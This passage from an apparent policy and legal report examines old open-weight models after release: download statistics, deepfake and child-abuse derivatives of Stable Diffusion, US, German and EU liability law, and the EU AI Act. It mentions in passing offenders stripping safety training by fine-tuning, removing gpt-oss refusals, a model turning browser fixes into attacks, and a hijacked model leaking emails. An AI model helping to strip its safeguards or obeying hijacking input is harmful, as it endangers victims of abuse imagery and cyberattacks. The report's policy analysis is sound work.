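That account describes its contents as "Legacy deprecated Stable Diffusion models". The label is accurate, but visitors learn from it only that the model is old. Runway's statement had mentioned maintenance but not child abuse, so the people running mirrors had no official warning to copy. Runway could instead have removed the files but kept the page, and used it to explain the danger and link to a safer model.

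Stability AI's own pages for versions 2.0 and 2.1 later stopped loading too, and one user in the middle of a project had to look for unofficial copies. A developer that wants people to move to a safer model should at least keep that model available.

### What downloads can and can't show

Hugging Face displays a model's downloads over roughly the past month. The published figures for Stable Diffusion 1.5 declined unevenly after Runway deleted the model's page.

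| Date | Monthly downloads of 1.5 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024, before removal | More than 6 million | IEEE Spectrum |
| Early 2025 | More than 3 million | Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand* |
| April 2025 | 3.77 million | Hugging Face |
| November 2025 | 2.36 million | Hugging Face |

The drop of about 60% in downloads over 15 months is a poor measure of how many users left, because much of the traffic probably came from automated systems, as with Log4j. Six million downloads a month is about 200,000 a day, and it is hard to believe that so many new people discovered a two-year-old model every day. A program that starts 100 temporary cloud machines a day, each of which downloads the model again, adds 3,000 downloads a month, even if only one person uses it.

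Download counts can be erratic. The same mirror hosts a companion model that fills in missing parts of a picture. Its monthly downloads fell 86% between April and November 2025, from 3.31 million to 476,000, while the main model's fell 37%. A few automated systems changing their settings could explain such a large drop more easily than millions of people losing interest.

Download counts also leave out people who saved a copy or use a derivative that contains the model's weights. Offenders who work offline to avoid detection are especially likely to be missed.

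These problems also affect comparisons between old and new language models, such as successive versions of Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. A new version may overtake an old one in downloads only because new projects choose it, while existing products keep running the old one. New derivatives are a better sign of current demand, because someone chose the parent model recently. A fair comparison would count how many derivatives of each version people upload each month, rather than the total, since an older version has had longer to accumulate them.

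Even then, a switch from one Llama or Qwen model to the next would be weak evidence for the hypothesis, because most users of a general language model want better answers and may switch to get them. The harder test is whether people leave a model when its successor lacks the ability they want.

### Which models do deepfake makers and offenders choose?

Hawkins and colleagues studied derivatives that generate pictures of real, identifiable people, usually without any sign of their consent. They first collected all 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai. People had downloaded these almost 15 million times since November 2022. Some of the people depicted were hardly famous; one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

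About 80% of these models were LoRA adapters, small add-on files that a developer could also use to distribute repairs. According to online tutorials, making an adapter can take as little as 15 minutes with 20 pictures of the person and a graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with Stable Diffusion or Flux in their names to find out which base models people were adapting. Black Forest Labs released Flux, a newer family, in August 2024. The researchers left out rarely downloaded models and plain copies of the base models, then labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand from their names and descriptions. They generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they judged what each model was for but not how well it worked.

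| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives examined | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Derivatives that target real people | 810 | 1,271 |
| Share that target real people | 7% | 29% |
| Downloads of these derivatives from Civitai | 759,049 | 721,705 |

About 96% of the derivatives that target real people depict women. Derivatives of this kind built on Flux had almost as many downloads from Civitai as those built on Stable Diffusion, although Flux had been available for only about five months when the data ended. In December 2024, 44% of the Flux adapters uploaded to Civitai were for deepfakes.

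People who make deepfakes switch models quickly when a new one suits them. Flux produced better images and was cheap to customise, but it came from a different company and was not a safer replacement for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The study also groups all versions of Stable Diffusion together, so it can't show whether the filtered versions drew anyone away from 1.5. It covers only models that people shared publicly.

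Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment processors. 404 Media found that users had organised to save the models before the ban and had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. People who go to that much trouble to keep a model are unlikely to stop using it just because its page marks it as deprecated.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which works to remove child abuse images from the internet, found some movement towards newer base models on offenders' forums. Its *AI CSAM Report Update* (2024) found that 35% of the custom models directly linked to by users of one dark-web forum were for a newer base model, and the rest were for older ones. The report redacts the models' names. Forum users recommended the newer model for its image quality. They were dismissive of safety features, and one predicted that large-scale fine-tuning would override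 any safety training.

Yet in November 2024, Thorn still described 1.5 as the most popular base model among these offenders. The two findings are compatible, because about two-thirds of the custom models in the IWF's sample were for older versions. Together they suggest a slow and partial move to newer models, which offenders were making to get better pictures.

More recent evidence is less specific about model versions. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open-source systems "the tool of choice" for these offenders and describes a forum that offered 202 custom models in December 2025, but doesn't break these down by base model. The IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. Offenders presumably needed newer tools for most of these, because 1.5 was designed for still images. IWF (2026) also found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half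 of 2026 than in all of 2025.

IWF analysts also saw offenders warn each other against models that run on a company's servers, because the company could trace users. A developer that replaced its open-weight model with a safer hosted one would therefore be unlikely to attract these users, however good the new model was.

### One million users

Suppose an old model has 1,000,000 users, 1% of whom intend harm, and the developer releases a safer successor. Of the users who intend no harm, 90% switch to it, but only 20% of those who intend harm do. That leaves 107,000 people using the old model, and about 7.5% of them intend harm. These numbers are invented, but the share of remaining users who intend harm rises whenever they switch at a lower rate than the other users.

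| | Intend no harm | Intend harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the successor | 990,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Switch to the successor | 891,000 | 2,000 | 893,000 |
| Stay with the old model | 99,000 | 8,000 | 107,000 |

Use of the old model falls by 89%. Whether this is as successful as a chart of downloads would suggest depends on what was wrong with the model. If it had a flaw, such as a weakness to hijacking, the successor protects 891,000 people who would otherwise have been exposed, a result few safety notices could match.

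If the problem was a misuse capability, 8,000 of the 10,000 dangerous users still have it. They now make up about 7.5% of the old model's users, compared with 1% before. The effect on total harm also depends on what the other 2,000 do with the successor. Let r be the harm that one of them causes with the new model, divided by the harm the same person would have caused with the old one. If each of the 10,000 used to cause one unit of harm, the new total is

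total harm = 8,000 + 2,000r

If the successor's safeguards hold completely, r is 0 and harm falls by 20%. If users can strip the safeguards and get the same results as before, r is 1 and harm doesn't change. If they strip the safeguards and the better model makes them twice as harmful, r is 2 and harm rises by 20%. The last case is a serious possibility because some forum users preferred newer models for their quality and expected to override the safety training.

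The successor does make it easier to justify removing the old model from the hubs, because fewer harmless users would be inconvenienced. In this example, removal would have inconvenienced 99 harmless users for every dangerous one before the switch, but only about 12 afterwards. A developer could therefore release the successor first, give people some months to move, and then withdraw the old version with an explanation, though this wouldn't stop anyone with a saved copy. About 92.5% of the remaining users would still be harmless, so a hub shouldn't treat someone as a suspect merely for using an old model.

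### Does an old model become less dangerous?

One could argue that developers need not worry much about old copies still in circulation, because people who misuse models also want the best one and will eventually abandon the old ones. A note on an archived copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face describes the model as several generations behind. The rapid adoption of Flux for deepfakes supports this view, as does the movement to newer models that the IWF saw on the forum.

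A successor is safer because it is worse at the dangerous task, or at least more reluctant to do it, so people who want to do that task have no reason to switch to it. They switch when someone releases a newer model that has the same ability and no better protection. The old model then matters less, but only because the danger has moved to the newer one. Stable Diffusion 1.5 may have lasted so long among offenders partly because its immediate successors were filtered.

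An old image model produces the same kind of picture now as it did in 2022, and a fake that was convincing enough to blackmail a child then would still be. People can also improve an old model by fine-tuning it with newer methods, so it may become more dangerous over time.

The value of an old ability depends mainly on whether its targets can adapt. A model that finds holes in browsers becomes less useful as defenders use stronger models to find and close those holes first. But GLM-5.3 built its attacks from newly published fixes, and someone could repeat that with each new release as long as users are slow to update. Instructions for making a poison stay correct indefinitely, and no software update can protect people from it. Developers can therefore reasonably argue that some cyber capabilities will become obsolete, but they shouldn't rely on that argument for abuse images or for chemical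 and biological weapons.

### What data would settle the question?

The missing evidence is a count of harmful use by model version over several years. Some of the data exists in image metadata, which, according to the IWF, sometimes records which model and adapters produced an image, although people can remove it. Analysts could publish the share of abuse images that come from models of different ages, without naming the models, to avoid guiding offenders to them. The sample would over-represent offenders who don't remove the metadata, but the trend would still be informative if that bias stayed roughly constant.

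To track ordinary users, companies that run models for others could report how many requests each version receives, which is a much better measure of actual use than downloads. Hubs could separate automated downloads from those by people, and count the new derivatives of each version every month. To test deprecation notices, a hub could pick half of a risky model's derivatives at random, display a warning and a link to the successor on their pages, and compare their downloads with those of the other half. To see whether a notice also affects misuse, researchers could label the derivatives by purpose, as Hawkins and colleagues did, and check whether the harmful ones lose users as fast as the rest.

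## Does tort law require a warning about dangers found after release?

Tort law lets people claim compensation from whoever wrongfully injured them. In many American states, a manufacturer that discovers a serious danger in a product it has already sold may have to warn people about it, but rarely has to recall or repair the product. These rules suit open weights because a developer can publish a warning but can't retrieve copies. However, judges developed the rules for purchased machines, and it is unclear whether they cover a file that anyone can download for free.

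### The four conditions

The usual starting point is section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which the American Law Institute (ALI), a body of judges, lawyers and law professors, published in 1998. A restatement summarises the law that judges have made, and it binds nobody until a court adopts it. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court adopted section 10 in *John A. Lewis vs. Ariens Company* (2001). Under this rule, a business that sells or otherwise distributes products is liable for harm to people or property if it failed to give a warning that a reasonable seller would have given. A reasonable seller would warn if four conditions all hold:

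1. The product poses a substantial risk of harming people or property, and the seller knows this or reasonably should.
2. The seller can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
3. The warning can reach those people, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The duty to warn can arise even if the product had no defect when it was sold. This matters for AI models, which can become more dangerous after release.

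The conditions are deliberately demanding. James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, the professors who led the drafting, called post-sale warnings a "monster duty" and "timeless", according to Law Journal Newsletters (2003). A seller might have to keep warning people for as long as anyone uses the product, which could be indefinitely for model weights because they don't wear out.

The Massachusetts case shows how the second condition limits the duty. In 1988 John Lewis lost four fingers in a snow blower that Ariens had made in 1966. He had bought it second-hand in 1982, after studies in 1971 and 1975 had described accidents with such machines. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court ruled for Ariens because the company could not reasonably have identified Lewis, and a warning in the 1970s would have gone to someone else. A person who gets a model from a re-uploaded copy is in much the same position.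 But a lower court in the same case had suggested that a very urgent danger to very many people might require a warning through the internet and the press.

The court also limited the duty to dangers, so manufacturers don't have to tell owners about every safety improvement. A developer that releases a safer model would therefore not have to notify users of the old one unless the old one posed a substantial risk.

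States differ on all of this. Iowa adopted section 10, while Kansas, New York and North Dakota weigh similar factors, including how hard it is to find the product's users. A New Jersey statute covers dangers a seller "discovers or reasonably should discover" later, according to *After The Sale* by the law firm Riker Danzig. A federal appeals court concluded in 1998 that Nebraska would not impose the duty.

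### Why a duty to warn is not a duty to recall

Two Michigan cases, decided 36 years apart, show how far courts tend to extend the duty to warn after a sale. Judges and scholars usually trace that duty to the first, the Michigan Supreme Court's *Comstock v. General Motors Corp* (1959). In January 1954 the owner of a 1953 Buick brought it to a garage because its power brakes had failed. The assistant service manager forgot about the brakes, drove the car across the workshop and crushed the leg of a mechanic, Robert Comstock. Surgeons later amputated the leg.

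General Motors already knew about the fault. Garages had begun to see sudden brake failures within weeks of the 1953 Buick's launch in autumn 1952, mostly because a sealing ring leaked brake fluid. In the last quarter of 1953, the company supplied dealers with 7,988 repair kits and told them to fix every 1953 Buick that came in, at the company's expense and without telling the owner. The company did not contact owners itself, and the service manager testified that he had not been allowed to write to them.

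The court held that General Motors should have taken all reasonable means to warn buyers once it discovered the defect. Boyle (1996), in *The Expanding Post-Sale Duty of a Manufacturer*, quotes the court's reasoning that a seller must warn of a danger it knows about at the time of sale, so it has "a like duty" when a hidden defect emerges shortly afterwards. The duty protected Comstock even though he neither owned nor was driving the car.

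A model developer could repeat this mistake by quietly replacing the weights on its download page. New users would get the repair, just as Buick owners who happened to visit a dealer did, but existing users wouldn't know about it.

In *Gregory v. Cincinnati Inc* (1995), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that manufacturers have no continuing duty to repair or recall their products. A sheet-metal bending machine made in 1964 had crushed Michael Gregory's thumb in 1986. He argued that the manufacturer should have recalled the machine or fitted it with safety guards, and a jury awarded him $1 million. The court feared that jurors who heard about later safety devices would judge a 1964 design by later standards. It also thought legislatures and government agencies were better placed to weigh the cost of locating and refitting old machines.

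The Michigan Supreme Court also read *Comstock* narrowly, as a case about a defect that existed when the car was made but that nobody could have discovered then. Under that reading, sellers owe less than they would under section 10. If a model became dangerous only because someone invented a new way to use it, a Michigan court might find no duty to warn. But in January 2026, according to the State Bar of Michigan, the state's Court of Appeals held that a statute limiting failure-to-warn claims does not limit a seller's duty of reasonable care after a product has left its control. In that case, an importer of electric bikes allegedly kept quiet after customers reported damaged forks.

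Section 11 of the restatement takes the same position as *Gregory*. Reed Smith (1998), a law firm, explains that a manufacturer does not have to recall a product unless a statute or regulation specifically requires it. Otherwise, a seller is liable under the section only if it starts a recall voluntarily and fails to carry it out with reasonable care. A developer that takes a model off its hub should therefore avoid calling this a "recall". If it promises to contact every registered downloader and then emails only half of them, an injured person could argue that it ran the recall carelessly.

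Some courts have gone further and required manufacturers to refit products they had already sold. Boyle describes a 1994 California decision about a crane that met industry standards when it was sold in 1981. The manufacturer made a safety device standard on new cranes in 1988, and the court held it negligent for not doing enough to fit the device to old ones. A year earlier, the Kansas Supreme Court had refused to impose such a duty on a maker of farm machinery, although a simple device would have prevented the injury at modest cost. The court reasoned that a duty to refit old machines would punish manufacturers for making durable ones and discourage them from improving safety. For open weights, the equivalent of refitting would be to publish a repaired version, since the developer cannot install it on other people's systems.

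### Is a free download a product?

Section 10 covers only businesses that sell or distribute products, and *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) finds that the law is unsettled on whether AI models are products. In 2025 a federal trial court in Florida held that a Character Technologies chatbot was a product. A Missouri appeals court held the same about Lyft's ride-hailing app. A California trial court held that social media platforms were not products, but let negligence claims against them continue.

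A weights file is further from the traditional idea of a product than any of these, because it does nothing until someone runs it with other software. A court could compare it to a machine part, or to the information in a book, which American courts have generally kept outside product liability. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that judges should ask whether something exposes society to grave, widespread harm instead of whether it is tangible. Under that test, highly capable open weights would probably count as a product, while a student's small experimental model would not.

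The other doubt is whether anyone has sold or distributed the model commercially. A developer that charges nothing may still have done so, because the restatement counts businesses that give products away to promote other commercial activity, such as a company that hands out free samples. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer that releases weights for commercial advantage has arguably made a commercial distribution, but one with no such motive almost certainly hasn't. A company that gives away weights and sells access to the same model on its own servers would therefore be easier to sue under product liability than a university laboratory.

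Courts could extend the rule to non-commercial releases, but this could make the wrong people liable. Product liability generally applies to every business in the chain of distribution. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a hobbyist who puts an open model into a free app. If the original developer's non-commercial release counted as distribution, the hobbyist's app presumably would too, and the hobbyist could be liable for a defect in someone else's model.

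Someone who can't sue under product liability can still sue for negligence, which requires neither a product nor a sale. American law generally requires people to take reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm. Another volume of the restatement extends this duty to people whose earlier conduct, even if blameless, created a continuing risk. Releasing weights that later turn out to be dangerous seems to fit. Judges sometimes make exceptions for policy reasons, especially where a criminal inflicts the harm, but Ramakrishnan cites a Florida ruling that a holder of anthrax had to guard against its theft and criminal use.

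Whether model weights count as a product may matter less for warnings than for other claims, because Section 10 applies a reasonableness test and a negligence court would probably consider much the same factors.

The ALI is now working on civil liability for AI. Mark Geistfeld, who leads the drafting, published his own proposal in July 2026, summarized in The ALI Adviser. He would decide whether an AI system malfunctioned by comparing its performance with what consumers expect after an adequate warning, rather than treating any departure from the manufacturer's intent as a malfunction. A developer intends a safety filter to block all harmful content, so under the intent test the filter would be defective every time it missed something, however carefully the developer had built it. Geistfeld's test would give developers a reason to publish honest warnings, since warned consumers don't expect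 perfection. The test works less well when the victim is a bystander who never saw the warning.

### Applying the test to two dangers

Suppose 200 companies have built the same open-weight model into apps that explain prescriptions. A year after release, the developer learns that the model sometimes reads micrograms as milligrams, which would multiply a dose by 1,000. Suppose another developer learns that its model can turn published browser fixes into working attacks, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. If courts applied section 10 to both models, the analysis might look like this:

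| Condition | Dosage flaw: warn app makers | Attack capability: warn people running the model | Attack capability: warn browser makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial risk the developer knows about | Yes, an overdose could kill | Yes, if attacks could injure people or damage property | Yes, on the same condition |
| Identifiable people who don't know | Probably many of the 200 | Honest users perhaps, but attackers may already know | A few companies, which may not know |
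| A warning they can act on | They can turn the feature off | Attackers would ignore it | They can deliver fixes sooner |
| Risk that justifies the burden | Yes, a notice is cheap | Doubtful, because a notice could advertise the ability | Probably, because a private report is cheap |

The dosage flaw is close to *Comstock* because the developer knows about a hidden danger, and the app makers would want to hear about it and can protect patients at once. The developer could not identify everyone with a copy, but section 10 does not require a warning to reach everyone. The developer would have good reason to warn the companies it could find and post a public advisory. The objection in *Lewis* was partly about cost, and publishing a notice online costs far less than tracking down the owners of old snow blowers.

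The attack capability fails the test if the warning would go to the people running the model, because attackers would ignore it. Browser makers are more promising recipients. Recipients "need not be original purchasers" as long as they can reduce the risk effectively, according to a comment on section 10 that the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court quotes. The drafters probably had later owners in mind, so applying the comment to a company that has never used the model would be new. But doing so follows the purpose of the rule, and the warning would go to the people who can prevent the harm.

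To win compensation for a failure to warn, a plaintiff must also show that the failure caused the injury. This is often hard to prove, so many courts presume that people would have followed an adequate warning. It makes sense to presume this of a maker of medical apps, but not of a criminal. A victim of hacking may also be unable to show which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan notes that this is harder to show with open weights than with a hosted model, whose owner can keep logs, and that the difference gives developers a perverse reason to choose the riskier form of release.

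Section 10 also covers only harm to people and property. If a hijacked model forwards a firm's confidential emails to a stranger, the loss may be purely financial and fall outside the rule. Ramakrishnan argues that courts should extend negligence to some economic and emotional injuries where a model behaves much like a human wrongdoer. Until they do, developers might have no duty under section 10 to warn about this kind of flaw, which is one of the most plausible in an AI agent.

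A developer might also have to warn about dangers that others add by fine-tuning its model. Sharkey compares fine-tuned models to the turbines in *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries*, where the US Supreme Court held in 2019 that manufacturers could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that their equipment needed but that they had not supplied. By this analogy, the maker of an image generator might have to warn people or add safeguards if it learned that users were fine-tuning it on child abuse images.

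The comparison with *DeVries* seems too generous to plaintiffs. The court, applying maritime law, limited the duty to products that require the dangerous part, and to cases where the manufacturer has no reason to think users will realise the danger. An image generator works without abuse images, and people who train it on them know the danger. *DeVries* would fit better if a model could run on ordinary computers only after compression, and the developer learned that compression caused the dosage errors.

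### Is it safer for a developer not to look?

A developer that monitors its released models may discover dangers it would then have to warn about. Its records could also help a plaintiff prove that it knew about them. Ramakrishnan adds that such knowledge can expose a company to punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation when the defendant's conduct was especially bad. A lawyer might therefore advise the company not to search for faulty derivatives.

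Voluntary help carries a similar risk. Under section 11, a company that starts a recall must run it with care. Boyle describes a 1979 Texas case in which Bell Helicopter developed a new rotor-blade system and told owners it was available. The court ruled that Bell should have required owners to replace the old blades, or recommended it in words that made the danger clear. The helicopter belonged to a Bell service station that had to follow the company's bulletins, so the ruling may apply only where a manufacturer has that sort of control, which developers of open weights usually lack. Still, the case is a reason for developers to describe a danger plainly when they publish a fix, instead of merely advertising a better version.

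The first condition of section 10 partly addresses the problem of sellers who avoid learning about dangers, because it covers what a seller *should* know as well as what it knows. A company can't escape the duty to warn merely by ignoring complaints or refusing to read published research. If other developers routinely search Hugging Face for derivatives, a plaintiff could argue that a reasonable developer would have done so too.

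Holding developers liable for dangers they should have known about gives them less reason to look when they are unlikely to be caught. Suppose a hidden danger would lead to $10 million in damages if a court found that the developer should have known about it, and looking for the danger and warning people would cost $500,000. If the danger certainly exists, not looking is cheaper only when the chance of such a finding is below 5%. But if only one model in ten has such a danger, not looking is cheaper whenever the chance of a finding, given that the danger exists, is below 50%. These numbers are invented and leave out reputational damage, but they show why a selfish developer might still prefer not to look.

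The law gives some protection to companies that act after an accident. Under the federal rules of evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use a later repair or warning to prove that the company was negligent or that its product was defective. So if a developer publishes repaired weights after an injury, the person who was injured generally can't use that release to prove fault. The protection is less useful for problems the developer finds before anyone is hurt.

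Sharkey is more optimistic about liability because she argues that lawsuits force companies to produce information. Her main example is prescription drugs, whose manufacturers keep studying side effects partly because patients may sue. But federal law also requires those manufacturers to run trials and update their warnings. American AI developers face much weaker testing rules, so the drug example doesn't show that lawsuits alone would be enough. Ramakrishnan concludes that tort law needs support from regulation, with government bodies or independent experts checking whether developers investigate risks properly. That seems right, especially for monitoring after release, because developers would no longer benefit from failing to look for dangers if the law routinely required them to look.

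### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle by statute whether AI systems are products. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers in federal court. BillTrack50's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) lists the bill's latest action as its referral to a committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

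The U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025) would do little for people injured by dangers that a developer discovers after release. A person suing over a missing warning would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk, or should have foreseen it, when the product left its control. Weights leave the developer's control on release day, while a hosted model arguably never does. A developer that releases weights could therefore have a lighter duty to warn than one that hosts its model, even though it has given up its power to fix the model. However, the bill would let states keep stronger protections, which should preserve the duty to warn after release in states that follow section 10.

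The bill would require a foreign developer to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits before making a model available there. If a court still couldn't hold the developer to account, it could hold the company using the model liable instead. An American business that built a product on a Chinese open-weight model might then have to pay for the model's defects. The bill would also prevent developers from unreasonably limiting their liability through their terms, which could weaken the disclaimers in most open licences.

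The bill exempts developers from strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification". A draft from the Senate Judiciary Committee limits this to changes that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. An open licence authorises people to modify the model, and OpenAI warned that attackers could remove the refusals from gpt-oss. The exemption might therefore cover very few derivatives, and a developer could lose it by warning how others might modify the model.

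Lawmakers have since proposed narrower rules for AI agents. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill in October 2026 to make developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

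### Germany's duty to watch a product in use

German law addresses deliberate ignorance more directly. Its courts have interpreted the general negligence rule in section 823 of the Civil Code to require manufacturers to monitor their products after sale. A manufacturer must collect complaints and also look for signs of danger, for example in accident reports and technical publications. If it finds a serious risk, it usually has to warn people.

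A manufacturer may also have to watch for, and warn about, dangers that arise when people combine its product with another company's. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held this in December 1986, in a case about a man who died riding a Honda motorcycle fitted with another company's handlebar fairing, a panel that deflects the wind. The fairing could make the motorcycle unstable at high speed. The court held that the same duty could apply to Honda's German sales company.

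The duty is strongest for accessories that the product needs, or that the manufacturer recommends or makes easy to attach, for instance by supplying mounting points. For other common accessories, the manufacturer may only need to follow reports and respond when they suggest a danger.

The motorcycle fairing is a better analogy for derivatives than the asbestos parts, because a fairing is optional, as fine-tuning is. A developer that publishes a fine-tuning guide has in effect supplied the mounting points for the fairing, so it could reasonably be expected to test the method it recommends. It could not test everything people might do with the weights, but it should respond if researchers report that a popular compression method makes the model dangerous. German courts do not appear to have applied the rule to open weights.

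In December 2008, the same court considered the limits of the duty in a case about electrically adjustable care beds that posed a risk of fire and could trap patients. An insurance fund that had supplied the beds to people at home paid for safety improvements and sued the manufacturer for the cost, but lost. The manufacturer had to protect people from injury, but it didn't have to provide a free repair if a warning was enough to remove the danger. The fund knew about the problem and was itself responsible for giving patients safe beds.

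The court added that a warning may not be enough if users can't judge the danger properly, or if they are likely to ignore the warning and endanger others. American law has no general counterpart to this rule. A misuse capability fits the rule almost exactly, so a German court might expect the developer to stop distributing the model and alert the authorities or potential victims, though it could hardly order the developer to retrieve copies that can't be found. But for the dosage flaw, the care-beds case suggests that a clear advisory to app makers could satisfy the duty even without repaired weights.

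### The new European directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, will apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly defines software as a product, a question American courts are still debating, and its recitals (the explanations before the legal text) treat developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The directive does not cover mere information or source code. A weights file is neither ordinary code nor a complete AI system, so a defendant could dispute whether the directive covers it, but a court could treat it as a component.

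Injured people will have to show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume some of this in technically complex cases. Only individuals can claim, so a firm whose confidential emails leaked could not. Individuals can recover for death, injury (such as a patient's from taking the wrong dose), medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data they don't use professionally.

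A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect probably did not exist when it placed the product on the market. It loses this defence if the product is still within its control and the defect results from software or from a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. The directive's definition of control includes the ability to supply updates. A developer of open weights can't change copies that others have downloaded, but it can publish a corrected version, so a court could find that it still has control under this definition.

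A developer that knew about the dosage flaw and published no fix could then be liable for later injuries. If it published a fix that an app maker didn't install, it would have a good defence, because the directive's recitals exclude cases where the product's owner fails to install a safety update. The directive doesn't itself require anyone to issue updates. It generally ends liability ten years after the product reached the market, which gives developers the time limit that Henderson and Twerski found missing from post-sale warnings.

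Derivative models will be harder to classify. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available commercially becomes the manufacturer of the new version. But a modification can count as within the original manufacturer's control if that manufacturer consented to it. An open licence permits every modification in advance, which looks like consent. Under the recitals, however, merely making it technically possible to add a component is not consent. Courts will have to decide whether releasing weights under an open licence is closer to consenting to modifications or to merely making them possible.

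The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a model would be exempt, and if a company built that model into a commercial app, anyone the app harmed could sue the company but not the volunteer. It is less certain whether a business that releases weights for free is exempt. The recitals treat software as commercial if the supplier charges for it or collects personal data for most purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility. They do not mention a company that gives away a model to attract customers for its paid hosting. A model with a restrictive licence might also not count as free and open-source software.

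When the danger is that people could misuse something the model can do, the main dispute would be whether the model is defective at all. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people can rightfully expect, taking account of foreseeable use. A kitchen knife isn't defective merely because someone can stab a person with it, and a developer could argue that a model skilled at finding security holes is a similarly useful tool. That argument would be weaker if other developers had kept the useful ability while blocking the attacks. If a court did find a defect, the developer could not reduce what it owed an injured patient merely because a criminal had also contributed to the harm.

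## What does the EU AI Act require after release?

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires some developers to keep assessing and reducing a model's risks while people are using it, whereas tort law mostly deals with harm that has already happened. These duties continue after publication for the most capable open-weight models, but the Act requires very little for nearly all others. It also gives developers no way to change or recall copies that people already have.

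The Act is binding. The European Commission's guidelines explain how the Commission interprets it, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. Most of the detail about what happens after release is in the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which is voluntary.

### Which models the Act covers

The duties fall on a model's provider, the company that develops it and places it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission counts offering a model for download in the EU as placing it on the market. The provider can be based anywhere, so the Act can apply to Chinese and American developers whose weights Europeans can download.

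The strictest duties apply only to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can do many tasks. Systemic risk is, roughly, a danger to health, safety, rights or society that arises from the abilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

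A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching this threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission can also add a model to the class even if it is below the threshold.

Even a very popular open-weight model may fall below the threshold. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of computing on H100 chips, or about 7.6 billion seconds. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so the most it could have done is

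7.6 × 10⁹ seconds × 10¹⁵ operations per second = 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations

Training runs rarely reach half of a chip's top speed, so the true figure is probably well below this maximum, and the Act probably doesn't presume that gpt-oss-120b poses systemic risk. The estimate isn't conclusive, because faster 8-bit arithmetic would double the maximum.

The threshold may also cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. But in a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They suggested that the Commission could raise the threshold or consider what models can do as well as how much computing went into them.

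Comparing models with the most advanced ones creates a problem for open weights. In early December 2026 the leading open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one, so its developer could argue that it doesn't belong in the class. But a model that can attack browsers can still do harm after a closed model gets better at it, and the open-weight developer can't monitor users as the closed model's developer can. If the Commission accepted this argument too readily, the open-weight developer's duties could end while copies were still spreading.

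### Why an open-source licence doesn't remove the main duties

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

Article 53(2) exempts free and open-source models from the first two obligations. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The licence must let people use, change and share the model, and the developer must not monetise it. An Apache licence should meet the licence condition, but a licence that forbids certain uses may not.

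The exemption excludes models with systemic risk, so their providers have all four duties. It also doesn't extend to Article 55, which requires providers of these models to:

- evaluate the model, including by testing it the way an attacker would
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

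This is consistent with the reason for the exemption. Publishing the weights and architecture gives outsiders much of the information the documentation would contain, but someone still has to find out whether the model could help a person build a weapon.

The duty to inform companies that build on the model is the closest the Act comes to a post-sale duty to warn. According to the European Commission, this information must help them understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and the provider must keep it up to date throughout the model's lifecycle. If a systemic-risk model sometimes read micrograms as milligrams, its provider would presumably have to add this to the documentation after discovering the fault. The provider of a smaller open-source model with the same fault would have no such duty. The duty also does not cover potential victims of misuse, such as browser makers, unless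 they build on the model.

### Who is responsible for modified versions?

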